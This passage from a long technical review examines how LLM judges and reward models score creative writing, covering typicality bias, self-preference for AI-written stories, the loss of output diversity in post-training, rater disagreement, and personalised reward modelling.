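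However, the large judge that rated the stories was an answer-only model from the same family as the smaller answer-only judges, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the answer-only side 42 times, close to an even split. Nobody asked people to read the stories. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on old stories poorly predicts what happens in training, but weak evidence that readers would prefer the results of answer-only judging.

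The generators' stories also became very similar. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side opened with the same line, even though the generator was near its highest rating. A judge that is shown only two stories for one prompt can't detect that hundreds of others open with the same line, and if both stories open with it, the line can't affect the verdict. A reader who used the generator every day would quickly notice the repetition.

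The same limitation could affect how a judge scores a valued flaw. An abrupt sentence fragment may be effective in one story and tiresome in the fiftieth, but a judge comparing stories for a single prompt would reward it equally in both. Preserving a taste for such flaws therefore requires measuring how often a generator repeats itself, as well as a better judge.

### Judges that favour AI-written stories

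Some AI judges also prefer AI-written stories to human ones more strongly than readers do. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared 100 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 stories by five language models. The 115 readers and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them.

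Readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every AI story a perfect 5. It rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, whereas readers did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration.

Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but Llama didn't write any of the stories. It seems to favour a style that many language models share. The preference may also be specific to Llama, the only judge in the study.

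The judge had trouble ranking the human stories too. Its scores correlated weakly with readers' scores for creativity (0.23) and hardly at all with their scores for surprise (0.01). This is partly because each story had only about two readers, whose average is a noisy measure of what people in general would think. Nearly all the readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories for those who chose to read in Italian. The translation may have smoothed out some of the rough sentences that made the originals seem human.

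Xia and colleagues report a similar preference in a wider range of models. Existing reward models were much less accurate at picking the winner from four stories when the winner was human-written and the other three were AI-written than when all four were AI-written. Their own reward model did better on the human winners, probably because many of its training pairs taught it to prefer human writing.

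Whether a preference for AI writing is a mistake depends on whose taste the judge is supposed to predict. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing degree programmes, compete with language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases, but a group of 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI version. The ordinary readers mostly praised clarity and flow, while the experts paid more attention to voice and to how technique served the meaning.

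A reward model trained on the ordinary readers' votes could therefore predict those votes accurately and still be wrong about most of the experts' choices. But the experts weren't simply loyal to human authors, since they preferred the AI version 62% of the time after the researchers trained the AI models on each author's complete works.

### The flaws that the screen removed

WritingPreferenceBench comes closest to testing deliberate flaws in its "Funny" genre, which includes absurd internet humour and fan fiction. The genre's scoring guidelines reward texts that break ordinary logic on purpose. The 14 general judges averaged 49% on these pairs in English and 45% in Chinese, compared with 55% and 52% over all genres. They may be marking down intentional nonsense as a mistake. But the humour also depends on slang and subcultures that the judges may not recognise, and the winning text in a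 pair isn't always the less logical one.

Training data for fiction can also teach a reward model to penalise every flaw, even a deliberate one. To make about 30,000 of their training pairs, Xia and colleagues had a language model rewrite human stories to add faults in style, tone or logic, and always marked the original as the winner. This is an easy way to teach a reward model what bad writing looks like. But these pairs, like the earlier ones that penalised jargon, include no examples in which the apparent fault is the better choice.

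The answers that Ying and colleagues discarded could supply some examples of flaws that readers like. Many of these answers are probably just bad, but the automatic screen could not measure whether a reader enjoyed a broken sentence. Annotators could score the discarded texts on the same 0-to-3 scale and select any that scored 3. An editor could then correct the apparent errors in those texts, and readers could choose between the two versions. If they chose the original, the flaw was part of what they liked, and researchers could check whether reward models also scored the original higher.

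## The preference for predictable text

A reader may pick the smoother of two stories because it seems better written or just because it feels more familiar. Typicality bias is the tendency of raters to prefer familiar, predictable text when quality is equal. This bias would lead raters to penalize many deliberate flaws, because a misspelling or a broken sentence is usually less predictable than the standard version.

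In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found signs of a preference for predictable text in people's ratings and worked out how tuning could amplify it. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for the same preference in small language models used as judges and found that training hardly adds to it.

### Equally correct answers

Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity using base models, which are trained to predict text but not tuned further. A base model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in turn, and conventional text tends to get high probabilities.

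The ratings came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people graded answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness grades. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with the reward

r = u + α ln p

where u is the answer's real usefulness, p is the probability that the base model gives it after the prompt, and α is the strength of the bias. If raters didn't care about familiarity, α would be zero.

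They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49. These estimates are too large to be due to chance. In the matched pairs, an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival had about a 41% chance of winning, compared with about 59% for an answer one standard deviation more typical.

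In four other preference datasets, the winning answer had the higher base-model probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because most of those datasets have no correctness grades to match on, and GPT-4 judged the answers in one of them.

Of two equally correct answers, one may be clearer or more complete, and a rater should find it more helpful. The regression also has no term for length, although raters often like longer answers and the later parts of a long text are easier to predict. Some of α may therefore reflect quality or length rather than familiarity.

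### How tuning amplifies α

Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned generator gives

tuned probability ∝ p × exp((u + α ln p)/β) = p^(1 + α/β) × exp(u/β)

because exp(α ln p/β) is the same as p^(α/β). Zhang and colleagues derive the same exponent. Among equally useful answers the last factor cancels, so tuning simply raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 7, so a phrasing that was twice as likely as an equally good alternative in the base model becomes 2^7, or 128, times as likely after tuning. Yet raters would choose the likelier phrasing only 60% of the time. If the base model used one phrasing 20% of the time and eight equally good ones 10% each, the tuned model would use the first 94% of the time. As with attractive faces, a perfectly accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this.

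However, the measured α can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. In a 100-token answer, doubling the probability of one phrase raises the average by only 0.007. The exponent for the whole text is then 1.06 instead of 7, and the more likely phrasing ends up 2.1 times as likely as the other. The figure of 128 illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate of what tuning does to real phrases.

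The bias matters more when two answers differ throughout. If one answer's average log-probability is 0.4 higher, the same α and β multiply its odds by about 11. By this estimate, typicality bias would have little effect on a single typo in a long answer but could nearly eliminate a consistently odd voice.

The probability p also depends on the prompt. Misspelled words are unlikely in an answer about traffic lights but much more likely in a text message from a tired teenager. A rater who likes typical text might therefore accept a flaw that the user requested and reject the same flaw elsewhere.

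Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt, which asks for five responses with a probability for each instead of a single response. When they asked one model five times for a joke about cars, it produced the same joke about a fork in the road each time. The new prompt produced five different jokes. People rated how different the two outputs in a pair were on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01 with the new prompt. Asking for five jokes without probabilities already gave 2.93, so the probabilities added little there. They mattered more for stories. A list of stories without probabilities scored 2.76, almost the same as separate requests (2.74), while a list with probabilities scored 3.06.

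### The same models as writers and judges

If training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make that model favour predictable writing when it judges other models' work. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with seven-billion-parameter models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both families' developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training.

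Both families start with a base model, which is first trained to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each of the seven checkpoints generated 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Eleven of the 1,400 outputs were empty, which left 1,389 stories.

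The researchers gave each story a surprise score, the average of −ln(probability) over its tokens. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. At first they scored the stories without the prompt, which made short texts look original because the scoring model had no context. For example, the single word "Silence" scored 6.2. They fixed this by adding the prompt before the story.

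A model tends to find its own writing predictable, so the base model of the other family did the scoring.

| Stage | OLMo-2 stories | Zephyr stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 | 2.105 |
| SFT | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| DPO | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| Final stage | 7.7% lower | – |

Zephyr's drop at SFT is roughly like going from eight equally likely choices for each token to five.

Every checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, with each pair presented in both orders. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was better and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. They then estimated how that probability changed with the difference in surprise, controlling for length.

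OLMo-2's judges slightly preferred the more predictable story, but its base model already did so before tuning. Zephyr's judges preferred the less predictable story slightly, if at all. In the main estimates, training didn't increase any judge's preference for the predictable story by as much as one percentage point. These estimates come from only ten prompts, so the true increase could be larger, with an upper bound of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in surprise.

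The two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, so the more predictable one usually came from a more heavily trained model. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some of OLMo-2's estimates changed sign. The results therefore put an upper limit on how far the judges' taste moved towards predictable stories, but can't establish which way it moved.

### When "creative" stops working

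Before interpreting any preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested each judge for basic competence. To pass, a judge had to prefer a story to the same words in random order in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

| Judge | Chose the real story as "better" | Chose the real story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
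| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked for the better story, but every trained judge failed when asked for the more creative one. Most of the failing judges tended to answer "A" regardless of the order of the stories. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, and the researchers suspect that it takes "creative" to mean "unusual". The question about the better story mistakenly contained the phrase "more better", but the two SFT judges also passed with the grammar corrected.

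If a developer tries to protect rough writing by asking judges this small to assess creativity instead of quality, the judges could reward gibberish. When given a story written for the prompt and one written for a different prompt, the judges preferred the matching story only 50% to 70% of the time, so they would probably also miss a user's request for a flaw.

### Raters, judges and reward models

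The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For two texts whose average surprise differs by 0.4, Zhang and colleagues' lower estimate of α implies that raters would pick the more predictable one about 56% of the time. OLMo-2's final judge would give that text about a 53% probability of being preferred. The raters' preference is about twice as large, but both are small, and the raters were judging answers to ordinary requests while OLMo-2's judge was scoring stories.

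Zhang and colleagues measured whether people's ratings contain a preference for typical text, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured whether training changes a model's verdicts. DPO doesn't train a model to output a verdict on which of two stories is better, so a preference for typical text in the ratings could change the model's writing without changing its verdicts.

A dedicated reward model is trained to predict votes, so it should pick up any typicality bias they contain. Neither study measured α in such a model. The weak correlations that Fein and colleagues found between reward and writing style don't settle whether reward models have this bias. Their measure takes the probability that one language model gives a text and subtracts the typical figure for other models, which isolates the style of that one model and removes most of what makes a text predictable in general.

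### Narrowing before the first comparison

Much of the narrowing happens before a model learns from any comparison. In both OLMo-2 and Zephyr, surprise fell at SFT and DPO didn't lower it further, although DPO did make each family's stories more predictable to that family's own trained model. Zhang and colleagues' results for Tulu 3 are similar. The base model scored 45.4% on a measure of how much its poems differed from each other, compared with 20.8% for the SFT model and 10.8% for the DPO model, so about 70% of the loss came at SFT. Raters' typicality bias can't have caused the loss at SFT through the comparisons, though the people who wrote or selected the example answers may have had similar tastes.

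How much variety each stage removes depends on its training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. One learned at SFT from the output of just two AI models and lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning at that stage, then another 4% at DPO. The other learned from a wider range of sources and lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. The two versions kept similar shares of the original variety, 38% and 34%.

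Some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. When each model wrote 16 stories for a prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories and the trained models about 2.6. Yet an LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Versions of Olmo 3 that skipped SFT and DPO kept almost all the variety but beat the base model only about half the time.

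The narrowing is easy to see in characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories by 20 language models, in which names such as Elara and Elias recur. (Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye", and Elara vanishes in all three.) Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one such habit, stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Banning the overused names led the models to overuse others, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half.

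SFT can also make a model's output more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. For the two photographs, two random raters agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while two outputs from a generator that always produces the clean one match every time. Before SFT, three of the four models gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After SFT on enough human answers, all four were close to the human rate. SFT also corrected some models that started out too varied on programming tasks.

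In principle, then, SFT on enough human writing with its rough sentences left in could bring a generator's roughness closer to the human level. The matching rate alone wouldn't prove that it had, because two pictures from a generator that drew 70% grainy and 30% clean ones would match 58% of the time, the same rate as for a generator that drew 30% grainy and 70% clean.

### Unpredictable or merely broken

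Good fiction is less predictable than what language models write. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the openings of stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Each model wrote the next sentence, then scored its own sentence and the author's for surprise. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising, and in most model families the gap was wider after instruction tuning.

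Some of that gap arises because each model scored its own writing. Sui therefore relied mainly on other measures that reduce this advantage, and repeated the test with a separate scoring model. The raw surprise ratio was similar for creative writing (3.1), essays (3.1) and news (3.3).

Surprise seems too weakly related to writing quality for developers to reward it directly. Sui compared surprise with quality scores from a reward model trained on experts' preferences. The correlation averaged 0.07 for human-written sentences and 0.11 for model-written ones. Sui concludes that the link is strong, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranking. In around a third of the tests, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprise. Tutone and colleagues also found almost no correlation between automatic token-based measures and readers' ratings of stories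 on any of 11 qualities.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good, and failed. Asking Zephyr for a story that it would give a probability below 10% didn't raise the surprise score. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, did. They then scored four of the resulting stories and four ordinary ones for coherence, without knowing which were which. The ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5, while the less predictable ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one of the less predictable stories, a map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries, and a character then asks how the river can be missing from the map.

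They also picked out the least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories, and two of the four they read scored 1 and 2. Over both tests, they judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs. The sample is tiny, with two raters, but it suggests another explanation for some of α. People may prefer predictable text partly because unpredictable text is more often incoherent, and a grade for correctness may not capture this incoherence.

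Measuring surprise didn't reliably locate the faults. The researchers marked seven sentences that broke the logic of three stories, and only one was among the most surprising quarter of sentences in its story. Openings and strange premises, such as "a deep blue river with no name", scored higher. Rewarding surprise could therefore favour nonsense as easily as a good strange line.

It would also miss flaws that fit their setting. If the tired teenager has already sent three misspelled messages, a fourth is unsurprising, and a correctly spelled one would score higher.

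## Answers that raters disagree about

Most raters seem to mildly prefer predictable text, but only a few may like rough sentences. Datasets with about three votes per item are poor at revealing such a minority preference. If 30% of readers prefer the rougher of two sentences, a panel of three includes none of them 34% of the time, whereas a panel of 25 almost always includes several.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements per item and found that language models, reward models and LLM judges tracked people's average ratings poorly on answers that people disagreed about. Much of this result follows from how the researchers picked those answers, so it is less direct evidence than it appears that reward models lose minority tastes.

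### Twenty-five judgements per item

The study used 50 open-ended prompts based on real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a two-sentence advert for car detailing. For each prompt, the researchers sorted many AI-written answers into 15 clusters and took one answer from each. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. The researchers also formed ten pairs of answers per prompt and had 25 people compare each pair, for another 12,500 labels. Raters could call one answer much better or slightly better, or call the two similar.

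The 2,296 crowd workers gave an average of about 14 labels each. The data can therefore show that people disagree about an answer, but they show little about whether the same person consistently likes the same sort of answer.

For the ratings, Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement mainly by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of raters who gave the score k. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same score and 2.32 when the ratings spread evenly over all five. It ignores how far apart the scores are. If 70% of raters give an answer 1 and 30% give it 5, the entropy is 0.88, the same as for a 70:30 split between 3 and 4. The answers with the highest entropy are those with widely scattered ratings, so this measure can pass over an answer that has a small group of devoted fans.

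For pairs, the formula was

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes

The disagreement score can be the same when raters are split between two answers and when they all agree that the answers are similar. If 12 raters prefer one answer, 12 prefer the other, and one calls a tie, the score is 0.5, the highest possible value. It is also 0.5 if all 25 raters call the answers similar.

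### How well the models matched the average

Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of scorer with the average human rating. The 56 language models scored an answer by how predictable its words were. The six reward models gave their usual scores. The four LLM judges were two models, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of grading instructions. The table shows the average correlation for each kind.

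| Answers included | Language models | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The most similar 40% within each prompt | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| The most similar 40% across all prompts | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| 120 with the highest entropy | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| 60 with the highest entropy | −0.030 | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| 30 with the highest entropy | −0.108 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
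| 30 with the least support for the most common label | 0.114 | 0.378 | 0.188 |

"Similar" here means that the answers had similar average ratings.

On the full set, predictability tracked people's ratings slightly better than the reward models did. The gap was wider on the pairs, where correlations averaged about 0.41 for language models and 0.20 for reward models. This fits the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured, although length could again explain part of it. The reward models also varied widely on the ratings. The smallest of the six, from the Tulu 3 family, did best at 0.462, while Nvidia's much larger Nemotron model scored only 0.084.

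One person's rating seems to predict the average rating better than a reward model's score does. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports agreement among the people who rated Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind the study. The weighted kappa was 0.44 between two random raters and 0.61 between one rater and the average, though kappas are only roughly comparable with correlations.

### Why contested answers lower the correlation

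Any scorer tracks human averages less well when those averages barely vary, even if its errors are no larger. In the same way, a thermometer that is often wrong by a degree or two tracks the temperature well over a year but badly over one afternoon, when the temperature changes less.

Selecting contested answers makes their average ratings vary less. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average exactly 3, so answers with very high entropy all have averages near the middle of the scale. The link is even tighter for pairs, because the disagreement formula depends only on how close the vote was, so the most contested pairs are by definition those in which neither answer had much of a lead.

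When Jiang and colleagues dropped the quarter of pairs with the clearest winners, the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10. By a rough calculation, most of that drop could come from the selection alone, even if the models were no less accurate on the remaining pairs. If one answer's lead over the other follows a bell curve centred on zero, dropping that quarter cuts the spread of leads to about 61% of what it was. This would lower a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.12.

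The results for answers of similar quality suggest the same conclusion. When the researchers picked answers of similar quality within each prompt, average ratings still differed between prompts, and the reward models' correlation hardly fell. When they picked them from the whole pool, those differences largely disappeared and the correlation fell from 0.330 to 0.096.

Jiang and colleagues write that their findings hold for other ways of choosing the contested answers, but in the last row of the table, the reward models did slightly better than usual on the 30 answers whose most common label had the least support. With only 30 answers, however, a scorer unrelated to the ratings would get a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of samples, so neither 0.378 nor −0.073 is strong evidence.

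A useful control would correlate one person's ratings with the average of the other 24 on each subset. If people also did much worse on the contested answers, the drop would be weak evidence of a problem specific to reward models.

A reward model that passed this test perfectly could still miss a minority's taste, because its target is the average rating, as it was for the LAION predictor. Suppose 18 raters give a rough story 2 and the other seven give it 5. The average is 2.84. A bland story that gets 3 from 21 raters and 2 from four has the same average, so a perfect scorer would rate the two stories equally, even though only the rough one has readers who love it.

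The study does show that reward scores give weak guidance on answers with similar average ratings, whatever the reason, and preference tuning can amplify small differences in score. Jiang and colleagues also argue that reward models give very different scores to answers that people like equally. That may be true, but a correlation can't show it because it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Testing the claim would require comparing predicted win rates with real ones, as with attractive faces.

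### The dispute over the "hivemind"

The paper's title refers to a different claim by Jiang and colleagues, that many language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In their main example, metaphors about time from 25 models formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). In data that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, about 90% of 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, so one idea dominated and many others were rare.

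Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the comparison behind the general claim. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas still typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. People also repeat each other, and have called time a river since antiquity, but nobody has compared the remaining convergence with how much people do this.

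The third dispute is about remedies. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt already helps somewhat. With their strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 34%, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

None of this directly affects the rating results. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same 50 prompts for part of their analysis, but they studied the generated texts, not the 31,250 human labels. They found that text similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers express the same idea. If Jiang and colleagues used this kind of similarity to form their 15 clusters, some of the answers that people rated may have been versions of one idea, which may explain some of the close votes.

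### How much disagreement is taste

Asking the same person again is the most direct way to tell taste from carelessness. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on strong ones.

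People with no preferences would agree with themselves about half the time. People who have a stable preference in every pair but follow it only 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which matches the result. If the raters of our two photographs were equally unreliable, a 30% vote for grain would mean only about 17% really preferred it. The sample is tiny and the task was different, so the 17% figure only illustrates how noise can make a minority look larger than it is.

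*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's ratings varied between items on the same theme. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but they didn't fall into distinct consistent and inconsistent groups, so a developer who wants to discard careless votes has no clear cutoff. Discarding contested pairs, as Ma and colleagues did for HPSv3, removes stable disagreement along with the noise.

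### Predicting the whole spread of ratings

A reward model can preserve some of the disagreement by predicting the distribution of ratings instead of a single score. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one answer beats another then depends on how often a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution exceeds one drawn from the second's. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of people will rate a grainy photograph 2 and 30% will rate it 5, while everyone will rate a clean one 3. The clean photograph wins 70% of comparisons, but the prediction still includes the 30% who strongly prefer the grainy one.

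Some models, including HPSv3, predict only the average and spread of the ratings, not the shape of their distribution. For the grainy photograph, these are 2.9 and about 1.4, which describe a bell curve centred near 3, a rating that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a method that can predict more than one peak, and it did so more often when people's repeated ratings of an answer were divided.

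Models can predict disagreement moderately well. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual variance was roughly 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets. Models that learned the full distribution of ratings often did better than models trained on the variance. However, the datasets included offensive language and hate speech, and people may disagree about those more predictably than they disagree about style.

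A wide prediction can mean that raters disagree or that the model is unsure. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats width as a sign that the model is unsure. A model that has rarely seen film grain might give a wide prediction even if everyone likes the picture.

The main drawback is that each answer needs more ratings. With 75,000 ratings, a developer can get three for each of 25,000 answers or 25 for each of 3,000. The developer doesn't need to know who the raters are, so this method protects privacy better than the others. But the model still can't predict which users want grain. It can only help a service that shows users several pictures to include a grainy one.

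### Fitting groups of users

To give grain to the users who want it, a developer has to know which user made each choice. One way is to assume that users fall into a few groups, fit a separate reward model for each, and work out a new user's group from their choices. Suppose 30% of users belong to a group that picks grain 80% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that picks it 20% of the time. After one grainy choice, the chance that a new user belongs to the first group rises from 30% to 63%. After three in a row, it is 96%.

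*P-GenRM* (2026) uses a softer version of this idea. It converts users' inferred preferences into lists of numbers and groups them around prototypes. It then refines each prototype using the past choices of the users in that group. The prototypes help the model judge answers for new users who have given little feedback.

Modeling groups of users takes less data from each person than modeling individuals, and storing a group label reveals less than storing someone's history. But the groups form around whatever divides users most. If people differ mainly over whether they like long answers, the model may find a long-answer group and a short-answer group, with the few people who like rough sentences scattered across both. Adding more groups could separate them, but the model would have fewer votes to learn from in each group.

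### Learning one person's taste

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies an individual approach to images. It starts with several existing scores for a picture's appearance and its match to the prompt, and gives each user their own weights:

personal score = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

It fits the weights to a limited number of the user's choices. The weighted combination represented users' preferences better than any single score, both for invented users and for real ones from Pick-a-Pic.

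However, the weights can only recombine what the original scores detect. If grain lowers every score, the only way to represent a user who likes grain is to give some scores a negative weight, which could also favour smeared faces and six-fingered hands. To avoid this, at least one score has to respond to grain separately from other faults.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) takes a more flexible approach. Its model takes a few pairs of pictures, with the user's choice from each, generates a written list of what that user seems to care about, and judges new pictures by those criteria. The list could therefore include "likes visible grain" even if no existing score measures grain. The image model in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) predicted both individual users' ratings and those of users overall better than HPSv3, so serving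 individuals needn't make a model worse for everyone else.

*PersRM-R1* (2025) reports accuracies of 93.8% and 94.6% on two text test sets, CCAT and CMCC, where an ordinary reward model of similar size scored 67.8% and 69.2%. Both sets are named after collections that researchers use to study authorship. The model may therefore be partly recognising a person's own writing style, which doesn't always match the style they prefer in other people's writing.

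Many tests don't involve real individuals. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common benchmarks, two of which construct users' preferences from aspects of answer quality. The third, PersonalLLM, simulates each user with a different combination of existing reward models. If all of those reward models penalise rough sentences, ordinary weighted averages of them can't produce a simulated user who likes rough sentences. A method could then do very well on the benchmark without being tested on this minority taste.

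Real preference histories are scarce. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used PRISM, where 1,287 users had about six conversations each, and a Reddit summary dataset, where 40 annotators each labelled about 3,750 pairs. To imitate a realistic service, the researchers allowed only 50 pairs for each new Reddit user. Fifty comparisons is still a lot to ask of a new user, and if only one pair in 20 involves a flaw, just two or three of the 50 will help show how that user judges flaws.

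A service can learn people's preferences from what they already do instead of asking about them, but then it has to keep a record of their behaviour. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model condenses each user's history into a short description of their preferences, interests and style. Users can inspect and correct such a summary more easily than a list of numbers, but it may also reveal far more about them than a single preference, such as whether they like film grain.

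### People whose taste changes with the context

Someone may want grain on an album cover but a clean picture in a shop listing. If a personalised model gives that person one fixed weight for grain, and their history contains equal numbers of both cases, the best fit is a weight near zero. The model would then predict that the person is indifferent to grain, even though they have a strong preference each time. A short written profile can fail in the same way, because a summary of "stable" preferences tends to leave out the exceptions.

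The remedy is to make the score depend on both the user and the request, which some of these methods allow. *P-GenRM* infers preferences at different points in a user's history and collects them across scenarios, so one person can have more than one preference. The image model that writes out a user's criteria is given the prompt for each earlier choice, so those criteria could include "grain for music, clean for products". A distribution can also depend on the prompt, but it would describe how people in general react to an album cover rather than how this user does.

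However, the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of kinds of task. Six conversations spread over three kinds leave only two for each, and people who follow their preferences only 80% of the time will often contradict themselves in two choices. Sharing information between users could help, because many users who like grain on album covers probably agree with each other about shop listings.

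Overall accuracy on pairs, the usual measure, could easily hide a failure here, as it did for the lo-fi prompts. A better test would show the same people the same two photographs under both requests, repeat the questions a few days later, and keep only the people whose choice reversed between requests both times. A personalised model would pass if its predictions for those people also reversed, using requests that were missing from their histories.
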